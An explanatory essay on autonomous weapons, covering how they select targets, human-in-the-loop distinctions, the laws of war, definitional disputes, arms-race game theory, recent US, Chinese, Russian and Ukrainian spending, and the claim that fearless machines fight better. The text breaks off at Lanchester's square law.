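# Autonomous weapons, military competition and the claim that machines without fear or pain fight better

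## What an autonomous weapon is and how it attacks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, both define it in nearly those words. Mines, ship-mounted guns, missiles and small aircraft all qualify if they can select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an activated weapon attacks when its sensor readings (heat, light, movement, shape, weight, radio signals) match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The profile describes a class of things, so no person has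 picked out the individual vehicle.

People often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely operated weapons and weapons that use terminal guidance. A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a person at a distance chooses and triggers each attack. For example, a pilot might fly a small quadcopter with an explosive charge into a truck while watching the video from its camera. An autonomous drone could have the same airframe, camera and charge, so a witness on the road could not tell which kind had hit the truck. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Terminal guidance makes the distinction less clear, because the pilot marks the truck on a screen but onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not define this as an autonomous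 weapon, because a person has already chosen the target.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. It does not fire weapons itself. For example, it might analyze a week of drone footage and intercepted calls and list the buildings that an enemy unit probably uses, and an officer would then order strikes on some of them. People confuse these systems with autonomous weapons because both may use the same image-recognition software and both can fairly be called "AI targeting". The difference is that an officer approves the targets a decision-support system proposes, after checking that may take an hour or only a few seconds.

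### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition, for example, is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. One that an army wants to use against tanks might carry a camera and a recognition program.

People do much of the targeting work before launch. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that they choose the category of target, construct the profile and set the level of confidence required for a match. For the tank-hunting drone, engineers may have built the profile months earlier by training the program on labelled pictures of tanks and other vehicles. The operator adds a search area of, say, four kilometres by three and a time limit of forty minutes, then activates the weapon. She may know from intelligence reports that a tank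 company passed through last night and that most of the villagers have left, but she does not know whether any tank is there now.

The drone reaches the area and flies a search pattern while its software scans the camera image for objects that stand out from the ground. At this stage the software detects only that something is there. The operator can watch if the drone sends back video, but without a radio link she sees nothing from this point on, and her information about the area becomes increasingly out of date.

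The software then classifies the object by comparing it with the profile and producing scores, for instance 0.87 for "tank" and 0.09 for "tractor". These scores measure how closely the object resembles the training examples, not whether it is a lawful target. A wrecked tank with medics working beside it may score as high as one in action. The operator may know how the software performed in tests, but she does not know what it is scoring now.

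The drone attacks if that score is above the confidence threshold and flies on if it is below. Suppose the search area contains ten tanks and two hundred tractors and lorries. A low threshold might pass nine of the tanks and 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, which is four. Almost a third of the thirteen possible targets would then be civilian, even though the program had correctly rejected 98 per cent of the tractors and lorries. A higher threshold might pass seven tanks and half a per cent of the civilian vehicles, which is one. The civilian share would fall to one in eight, but three tanks would escape. Whoever chose the threshold may have known the error rates from testing, but the outcome depends just as much on the mix of vehicles in the area, which nobody knew.

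Once an object passes, the software locks onto it and tracks it from one frame to the next. In this step, which Sari calls individuation, the machine narrows "tanks in this area" to one particular vehicle on its own. The track has to hold until impact, even if the vehicle drives behind a barn or a bus pulls up beside it. Without a link to the weapon, the operator does not know whether it has locked on, or onto what.

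Then the drone dives and the warhead explodes. Some designs break off the attack if the signal disappears. The operator may learn the result from the last frame of video or from another aircraft, or may never learn it. The operator chose a category of target, an area and a period of time but, unlike a gunner who looks at a tractor and mistakes it for a tank, made no judgement about the particular vehicle that was hit. This is why the ICRC warns that users do not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will trigger a strike, or when and where.

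### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the person's role in terms of a "loop" of control. A person in the loop approves each attack, as with the remotely operated quadcopter. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if she does nothing. A person out of the loop neither approves attacks nor supervises the weapon. Under the American definition, a weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous because it needs no approval to fire.

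The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between on and out of the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, so in a sense he supervises it, but the gun needs nothing from him to select and shoot. The entry makes a similar point about Phalanx, the American navy's automatic gun against incoming missiles, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system. People may oversee both, but they cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. (The entry also places a self-aiming rifle "on the loop" although a person selects its target, which shows how loosely writers use these terms.)

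The level of human control over a weapon can also change during a flight. A tank-hunting drone with live video and an abort button has a person on the loop until jamming cuts the link. The person is then out of the loop, though the drone's software hasn't changed. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. How useful that supervision is depends on how many seconds the operator has to act and whether the link holds.

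### Autonomy before machine learning

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine's sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is a certain weight. It selects whoever steps on it. Its search area is the few centimetres it covers, and it has no time limit unless its makers built in a timer. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and many states later banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they had done.

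Automatic guns have defended ships since the 1970s. One of them, Phalanx, detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at those that meet criteria set by its operators, because a crew would have too little time to approve each burst. Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, searches for its targets. As Sari describes it, a crew can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. It aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Harpy follows the same steps as the tank-hunting attack, but without a learned recognition program.

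Phalanx and Harpy use target profiles that few civilian objects fit. Little else flies at a ship the way a missile does, and an air-defence radar has a distinctive signal. Learned classifiers extend autonomous targeting to things that emit no such signal, such as a parked lorry, a particular type of building or a person. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. Its recognition mode learns the characteristics of target types before a strike, then compares them with its camera image. Its users decide in advance what it may do about secondary targets.

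The other change is that a trained program learns its target profile from examples, whereas Harpy's designers could list the signals in its library. The program picks out its own features and uses them as proxies for the ones that matter in law. It may have learned to recognise tanks partly by the mud around them, and its developers may find this out only when it fails to recognise one on a paved road. If users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, the ICRC regards using it as tantamount to firing blind. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because they may apply force in ways their users did not foresee. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a weapon could almost certainly not pass the testing that an army must do before fielding it. If a classifier is frozen after training, its developers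 can test it as often as they like, but only under conditions they have thought of.

### The three rules of war

An autonomous weapon is subject to the same law as any other weapon, and three rules matter most. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

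Under these rules, some targets fit a fixed profile better than others. A warship or a military radar is a military object by its nature and will still be one when the weapon strikes. A farmhouse is a lawful target only while fighters are making military use of it. A soldier stops being a lawful target if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, which can happen between launch and strike. The ICRC concludes that autonomous attacks on people are difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the rule of distinction. Timing matters even more for proportionality, which depends on who is near the target.

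Lawyers disagree about who has to make these judgements and when. The ICRC holds that people must make them, and must do so before activation because nobody intervenes afterwards. On this view, the operator must be sure that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. She can be sure of that only if the area is small, the period short and the type of target narrow.

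Sari thinks this cannot work as stated, because the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, and at activation there is no particular object yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objects does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. Part of the checking therefore falls to the machine, which he argues the law permits as long as people remain answerable for it. He sees three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, but this loses the speed that was the reason for using it. It can make the assessment itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk, which makes it considerably less useful. Sari is right that something has to gather information after launch,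 and on the ICRC's account too, only the weapon can do so. But his third option has the same recognition problem, because the weapon must be able to recognise a civilian at risk.

### Why there is no settled definition

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find no universally accepted definition of a fully autonomous weapon or test for whether a device is one. The most common definition is the American one, a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and count the ICRC and Human Rights Watch among those who share it, but consider it too broad for most purposes because it groups landmines, missile interceptors and armed drones together.

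Other definitions are stricter. British doctrine of 2017, since replaced, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A Harpy would not count by that standard. Britain could therefore say in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the wording had a political purpose. They also object to the 2022 definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires a machine that can change its own internal states and may also rewrite its own rules. They argue that no army could lawfully field such a weapon, so anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted a ban. China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria it used technologically and logically implausible.

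A state that defines the term narrowly enough can support a ban without giving anything up. A total ban under the broad definition would outlaw guns that navies have relied on for decades, so those who define the term broadly tend to ask for less. The ICRC, which uses the broad definition, insists that it seeks to prohibit only weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. It would restrict the rest.

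In September 2026 government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons, agreed on a non-binding "working characterization". As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, "in a way that results in loss of life". The group had disagreed over the verbs, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it that December. According to Sari, the worry was that a state might give a person a token part in one of the listed functions and then claim that its weapon fell outside the definition.

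According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained just before the text was adopted that it classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. Lundgren and Wood consider this still far too broad, because an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people when debris falls on a town. The chair added that drones can fall outside the characterization if officers have themselves identified a particular tank formation for them to attack, but that the same drones fall within it if they are sent to attack any tanks they find in a valley. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the text as descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

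### Five positions

People hold five positions on autonomous weapons, and some hold more than one. The first is a prediction that military competition will force states to deploy these weapons, because a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. The second is that machines fight better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor pain. Some who hold this view also argue that machines would kill fewer civilians, because a machine has no life to protect and so does not need to shoot first. Opponents answer that no machine should decide to kill a human being, however accurate it becomes. Others accept autonomy within limits, and want people to restrict what the weapons may attack, where, for how long and under whose supervision.

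## The case that competition will force states to deploy

The argument is that competition will force states to deploy autonomous weapons even if every government would prefer a world in which a person approves every attack. A government cannot see everything its rivals are building, and if requiring approval makes its own weapons slower or easier to jam, it could lose a war to a rival that doesn't require it. Most governments would consider defeat worse than the mistakes an autonomous weapon might make, so a cautious government deploys autonomous weapons. Its rivals reason the same way and deploy them too.

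This is right only if needing human approval is such a serious handicap in combat that no state can safely accept it. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow sets out the military reasons for thinking it a handicap. When he wrote, the usual example of an uncrewed weapon was the Predator, a large American drone that pilots fly by satellite, but most of his reasons also apply to small drones.

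### Why human approval can be a handicap

A jammer transmits noise on the radio frequencies that carry a remotely operated drone's video and its pilot's commands. Near the target, the enemy's jammer is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is, so the noise drowns out the commands and the pilot loses control in the last few hundred metres. If onboard software can finish the attack, the jammer no longer protects the target. The enemy can respond by jamming earlier and over a wider area, but this gives designers a reason to automate more of the attack.

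Sparrow expects the same problem on a larger scale. He argues that communication satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers, and that long-range drones would be useless without them. Submarines have to keep radio silence to avoid detection, which makes remote operation nearly impossible. With terminal guidance, however, a person can choose the target before jamming cuts the link. An army needs full autonomy only when the link fails before anyone has found a target, as might happen with a drone searching far behind the front.

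Human reaction time matters most in air combat and in defence against missiles. Suppose six missiles appear 15 kilometres from a ship, each flying at 300 metres a second, so that they will arrive in 50 seconds. An officer who takes ten seconds to check and approve each shot would need 60 seconds for all six, so at least one missile would get through even if every shot hit. Sparrow thinks that in future only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive such fights. The time available also depends on how fast the enemy reacts. If one side's aircraft respond in half a second, a pilot on the other side who takes two seconds is at a serious disadvantage. But many attacks are less urgent. A drone that has found a parked lorry can usually wait ten seconds for its operator's decision, if the two are still in contact.

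Remote control also becomes harder as the number of drones grows. A small attack drone usually needs its own pilot throughout its flight, so an army flying three hundred at once needs three hundred pilots and three hundred video links that do not interfere with one another. Sparrow points out that satellite and radio capacity limits how many large drones a force can fly in one theatre of war. If software does the flying, one person can supervise many drones, but that person still needs time to approve each attack. If a hundred drones each find a possible target every five minutes, their supervisor has to judge twenty a minute, or one every three seconds. Letting the drones attack without approval would be cheaper than training more supervisors.

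Soldiers are also scarce and small drones are cheap, so an army short of infantry has an obvious reason to send machines instead. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). That is a little under $3,000 each.

This last pressure supports the argument less than it first appears to, because a remotely operated drone already keeps its pilot away from the fighting. Autonomy also removes the need for a pilot. Sparrow counts that as a real saving, since pilots need training, salaries and medical care, and long, boring flights tire them and cause accidents. But somebody still has to charge, repair and connect the machines. The Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo argues in *Війна майбутнього отримала власну спеціальність* that robots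 change the skills an army needs but don't reduce the number of people it needs. It cites a Kyiv Post estimate that Ukraine has between 25,000 and 40,000 drone operators and pilots.

### Two versions of the game

If autonomy does give an advantage, whether this forces states to deploy depends on how they value the possible outcomes. In the simplest model, two states each decide once whether to deploy autonomous weapons or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the state prefers. In each cell, the first number is the state's own and the second is its rival's.

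| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 by holding back and 4 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the state gets 1 by holding back and 2 by deploying. Deploying is one point better in both cases, so the state does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do not help, because a state that believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own.

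These payoffs assume that a state would most like to be the only one with autonomous weapons. It might not. The weapons cost money, they might start a fight by accident, and other states or armed groups might copy them. A government that takes these costs seriously could prefer that nobody deploys:

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State deploys** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

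Now restraint is best if the rival restrains (4 against 3), while deploying is still best if the rival deploys (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side's best choice depends on how sure it is that the other will restrain. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Deploying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. A state that puts the chance at 70 per cent expects 3.1 from restraint and 2.7 from deploying, so it restrains. At 30 per cent it expects 1.9 from restraint and 2.3 from deploying, so it deploys. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for deploying, so deploying is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

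People who think deployment is inevitable can accept the assurance game and still argue that states will rarely trust each other enough to hold back. The one-half threshold depends on how bad it is for a state to lack the weapons when its rival has them. If that outcome means losing a war, and is worth −4 instead of 1, a state needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. But real states can change their choice later. A state that could field its own weapons within weeks of seeing its rival do so would lose much less by waiting, and would need less trust. However, its preparations may look like deployment to the rival.

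Enemies can both benefit from restraint. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that war is a "nonzero-sum game", in which some outcomes are better for both sides than others. Both tables have such an outcome, but only in the assurance game would two states that had reached it stay there without enforcement. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons were, partly because private companies lead its development and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

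### What states say and spend

American officials now speak as if they were in the prisoner's dilemma. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his senior staff to expect a long race in military AI, in which "speed wins". He writes that they must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which in AI research means systems that do not quite do what people intend. He wants soldiers to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and suppliers' contracts must allow "any lawful use", which stops companies from setting narrower limits.

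Two of the strategy's seven lead projects directly concern combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the steps of an attack. Much of the rest concerns data, computing, hiring and office software. The unclassified text does not order anyone to field a weapon that selects its own targets.

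In the budget request that followed in April, the Pentagon asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of this was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. Most reports put the office's share at $53.6 billion. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) notes that this would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of Ukraine's or Israel's. But part of the increase is a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's uncrewed programmes, including training and maintenance, for the first time.

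Congress had not agreed to the money by mid-October. The administration wanted to include it in a $350 billion defence package passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The House had passed a plan for only $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate bill offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through the ordinary budget, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group. Hegseth told an army conference on 14 October that he needed roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. Military Times treats that sum as separate from the $53.6 billion, but MeriTalk's reports place both inside the same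 $350 billion package, so adding them would probably count the same money twice.

If Congress refuses the funding, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and deploy such systems across the services, with a target date of October 2027.

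China's leaders use similar language about technology. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in July 2026 that the armed forces should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", the Indian news agency PTI reports. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first five-year plan since Xi took power to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. The 2026 defence budget is 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion). It grew by 7 per cent, the smallest rise since 2021, according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). The budget covers the whole military, so it does not show how much China spends on autonomous weapons.

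Chinese military writers sound more cautious than Hegseth on human control. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, found 45 articles in the Chinese military press in 2018 affirming that a commander makes the final decision, and 153 in 2025, according to UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, a Ukrainian summary of his work. In these articles, AI may analyse data and propose options for the commander. Official newspapers are a better guide to what the leadership wants officers to think than to what its weapons can do. A *Foreign Affairs* study that Lim cites concludes that Chinese forces are already testing AI for guiding weapons and making decisions.

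Russia is reorganising its forces around drones. Its navy began forming regiments for uncrewed systems on 1 July 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports, and a centre called Rubikon supports troops at the front and directs research. Ukraine has the most pressing reason to replace soldiers. "Robots should fight, not people", its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September, when he launched a private network of firms called the Army of Robots. He wants robots and drones to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Fedorov has a commercial interest in promoting this goal, because he is founding a company in this business with backing from Alex Karp, who runs the American military software firm Palantir.

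### Whether this is an arms race

In an arms race, states build up weapons because their rivals are doing so. The spending fits that description less well than the totals suggest. Military Times breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Stopping enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 |
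| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

The budget line for autonomy is about 8 per cent of the total, less than a third of what the Pentagon wants for counter-drone defences. The phrase "AI arms race" in Hegseth's strategy appears in a passage on building software from interchangeable parts. Some motives have little to do with rivals. Research that Lim cites suggests that China's leaders see AI as a way to make up for inexperienced officers, and Lim himself connects their interest in AI with Xi's purges of the high command.

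The best reply is that the budget line for autonomy leaves out most of the cost of an autonomous drone, which falls under procurement and supply because autonomous and remotely operated drones can share the same hardware. A state that owns half a million remotely operated drones might make many of them autonomous by changing their software, at a small fraction of what the drones cost. Hegseth expects the American stock of one-way attack drones to run into the millions.

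States are also reacting to one another. The Institute for the Study of War finds that the Chinese military has taken a particular interest in Rubikon, and Chinese television showed air-defence units in July practising against targets that resembled long-range attack drones. The American think tank FPRI (2026) interprets Hegseth's strategy as an attempt to get ahead of China by learning and replacing equipment faster. This is good evidence that states are competing in drones and military AI, but much weaker evidence that they are racing to remove people from the decision to attack, because an army that meant to keep a person approving every strike would have reason to make the same purchases.

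### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

Talk of inevitability can change what states do, so a government that announces a race may help to start one. In the assurance game, a state holds back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If its officials become convinced that the rival is bound to deploy, their estimate falls below one half and they deploy first. The rival sees the new weapons, lowers its own estimate and deploys too. The prediction comes true only because people believed it. Each state ends up with a payoff of 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

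Talk of competition also makes deployment look inevitable when it is a choice. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 to counter China with vast numbers of cheap drones. According to Defense One (2026), the programme was struggling by 2025, with no permanent home, no steady funding and critics in Congress, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. The rivalry with China was as real as it had been in 2023, but Replicator lacked support in Washington, which people there could choose to give or withhold.

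Those who expect deployment have an answer to both points. The setback to Replicator may have been only a delay, since its work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and the administration then requested more than two hundred times that group's previous budget. And a state cannot make its rival trustworthy by speaking more hopefully about it. If the rival wants to be the only one with these weapons, a low estimate of its restraint is correct, and the state that restrains itself gets a payoff of 1. Jamming also creates pressure for autonomy whatever officials in Washington and Beijing believe about each other, because a Ukrainian unit that loses its drones to Russian jammers needs a solution this month.

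That reply is convincing about the pressure on states to deploy, but less so about whether they will. Sparrow accepts that competition between states is driving the development of autonomous weapons, and concludes that a global treaty may be the only way to prevent it. He adds that perhaps people ought to resist even an inevitable weapon. In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to do more than build trust, because a state gains a point by cheating even when its partner keeps the bargain. If inspectors caught 60 per cent of cheats and the penalty were two points, a cheating state would lose 1.2 points on average. The lone deployer's payoff would then fall from 4 to 2.8, below the 3 it would get by holding back.

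## The case that machines without fear or pain fight better

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine fights better than a soldier because it feels neither fear nor pain. If they are right, an army would gain from replacing soldiers with machines even if no rival did the same.

The argument predates current AI. In 2003 Gordon Johnson led a study of military robots at US Joint Forces Command, which tested new ideas for all the American armed services. The command's press release about the study, *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), suggested that networks of autonomous robots might be normal on the battlefield by 2025. It said that robots "don't have fear, they don't get hungry, sleepy, or tired", and that they cost less than people. The New York Times published Johnson's best-known version of the argument in February 2005. "They're not afraid," he said. "They don't forget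 their orders." Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010) repeats those lines under his name. American Scientist (2009) prints a longer extract, without his name, that ends with the claim that robots will do a better job than humans.

Mike LeBlanc sells robots, which Johnson did not, although Johnson's team did want the Pentagon to set up an office for them. After 14 years in the Marine Corps, LeBlanc co-founded Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid robot called Phantom. Campbell's *March of the Machines* (2026), an article in TIME, brought his views to a wide audience that March. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), an expanded reprint, quotes him as seeing "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". The line that robots do not suffer from fatigue or fear is the reporter's wording,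 in a passage on LeBlanc's position. LeBlanc talks more about saving soldiers than about robots outfighting them. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* he asks people who find armed robots frightening to remember that the alternative is "someone's son or daughter".

His company, Foundation, needs the Pentagon to agree with him. It leases its robots for $100,000 a year each and has deployed about ten, including a few on trial in Ukraine, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. Its production target for 2026 was 10,000 robots, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. The company also claims $24 million in Pentagon contracts, but Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that experts dispute its claims about contracts and deployments, which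 also conflict with federal records.

People with no commercial interest in these weapons have also found the argument persuasive. In *Robots in War*, a survey paid for by the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) describe robots as immune to sleep deprivation, fatigue and low morale, and expect each one to do the work of many soldiers, though most of the paper is about what could go wrong.

### The premises

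Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Fear and pain make soldiers fight worse.
2. Machines have neither.
3. Machines lack nothing else that is equally useful in a fight.

If all three are true, machines fight better.

Studies of soldiers under fire can show how much fear and pain impair fighting, and whether they also help, for example by keeping a sentry alert or stopping a man from running on a broken ankle. Hardly anyone claims that today's weapons feel anything, but only their record in combat can show whether they keep going where soldiers would stop, and whether they fail in ways that soldiers do not. An army that takes soldiers out of a fight has to get judgement from somewhere else, so experiments on people who supervise targeting software help test the claim that machines lack nothing useful. How governments behave when none of their own soldiers are at risk is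 a separate matter, because machines that win battles could still make a government too ready to fight.

### Four properties in one word

The word "fearless" covers four properties, and a weapon can have some of them without the others.

Machines differ from soldiers in how damage affects their behaviour. A soldier with a flesh wound may stop shooting because it hurts, even though his arms and eyes still work, while a robot with a hole in its casing carries on until a part it needs breaks. The absence of feeling cannot by itself make a machine a good fighter, since a rifle feels nothing either. A humanoid robot may not last long once damaged, because it moves using about 20 motors and a minor fault can disable any of them, The Independent (Uganda) notes.

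A machine has no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. A soldier usually wants to live, so he may stay in the trench when ordered to leave it, or shoot at a shape before he knows what it is. A machine's commander and designers decide how much risk it takes.

Machines do not get tired, but they can run out of power. In *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, Johnson told Lawlor (2003) that robots would not be hungry, sleepy or upset by a letter from a departing girlfriend, but he also called reliable, long-lasting power the hardest problem his team faced. Power is still a problem for humanoid robots, which need regular recharging. During TIME's visit to Foundation, a Phantom collapsed more than once.

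The last property is cheap replacement, which has nothing to do with feelings. Colonel Bruce Jette, who was bringing robots into the US Army in 2003, said he had no problem writing to a manufacturer to report that a robot had died and ask, "can we get another?" The magazine Strange Horizons quotes him alongside a Pentagon estimate that an average soldier costs about $4 million over a lifetime. For that money the army could now buy more than 1,300 small attack drones at the price it expects to pay, or lease one Phantom for 40 years. This comparison overstates the drones' advantage, since a soldier can fight many times and an attack drone explodes the first time it succeeds. People also get attached to machines. American Scientist mentions a soldier in Iraq who ran through gunfire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

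A remotely operated drone already has most of these properties. It feels no pain, doesn't try to survive, and can be replaced by a factory. Its pilot can still get tired, or frightened if the enemy is hunting for them. The lack of fear is therefore an argument for uncrewed weapons in general. It favors autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones only to the extent that the pilot's fear and fatigue spoil attacks, or that jamming and a shortage of pilots rule out remote control.

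### What fear does in a battle

Suppressive fire stops an enemy from acting by making it dangerous to show himself, whether or not any round hits. Two British studies in 1944 and 1945 worked out how many rounds an hour it takes to suppress infantry, according to a discussion published with The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017). The institute also quotes the American military historian Trevor Dupuy, who considered suppression perhaps the most obvious effect of fear on the battlefield.

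Infantry attacks depend on the defenders' fear. One group of soldiers fires at a trench while another runs towards it. Most of the bullets miss, but the defenders keep their heads down and so do not shoot the runners. If the trench holds a robot machine gun instead, near misses do not stop it from firing at the people in the open. The attackers have to hit the gun, which takes better aim or heavier weapons. *A Further Look at the Prediction of Weapons Effectiveness in Suppressive Fire*, an American study from the 1970s, examined which sounds of a passing bullet make it seem dangerous. A robot gun would keep firing despite those sounds unless it had a program for reacting to them.

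But soldiers keep their heads down partly because it keeps them alive, whether or not they are afraid. Suppose that anyone who looks over the edge of the trench for five seconds has a one in four chance of being shot. A perfectly calm soldier with orders to hold the trench until evening would stay down, because he could not expect to last a minute otherwise. A well-designed robot would also stay down if the army had no spare. It can stay up and shoot only if the army can accept losing it, and in that case much of the advantage that Johnson credits to fearlessness comes from cheap replacement.

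Johnson's main example, which he gave to Lawlor, is that soldiers take cover as soon as artillery starts firing, while machines would keep advancing. They would, but shell fragments also break cameras and motors. An advance through a barrage makes sense if the machines are well armoured, widely scattered or so numerous that enough of them arrive.

His argument about casualties depends less on robots being cheap. Johnson said that when a soldier is hurt, perhaps four or five others stop fighting to get him out. At that rate, ten wounded soldiers could take another 40 or 50 out of a company for a while, whereas a broken robot can be left where it falls. He also said that commanders generally consider a force unable to fight once it has lost 35 per cent of its people, but that an enemy would have to destroy every machine in a robot force. Fear is only part of the reason for the 35 per cent threshold.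 A company that has lost a third of its members has probably also lost officers, radio operators and people who knew how to use the heavy weapons. Robots that all depend on one radio relay could be worse off after losing a single machine.

Commanders could also give machines jobs that they would rarely give to people. Johnson's example is a frontal attack on a machine-gun position, which a commander would order infantry to make only in desperate circumstances. Robots could attack from the front to keep the gunners busy while another force came in from the side. Even if the gunners destroyed every robot, the commander would have learned where the guns were.

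A machine can also wait before firing. A nervous sentry may fire at a noise and give away his position, but a machine can let the intruder come within ten metres and identify him first. This has less tactical benefit if the intruder has a grenade. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues on moral and legal grounds that a machine able to wait would kill fewer civilians.

### How many soldiers a fearless machine is worth

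Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published a simple model during the First World War that gives a rough idea of how much all this could matter. His square law applies when all members of two forces can see and shoot at one another. It says that a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each member multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets.

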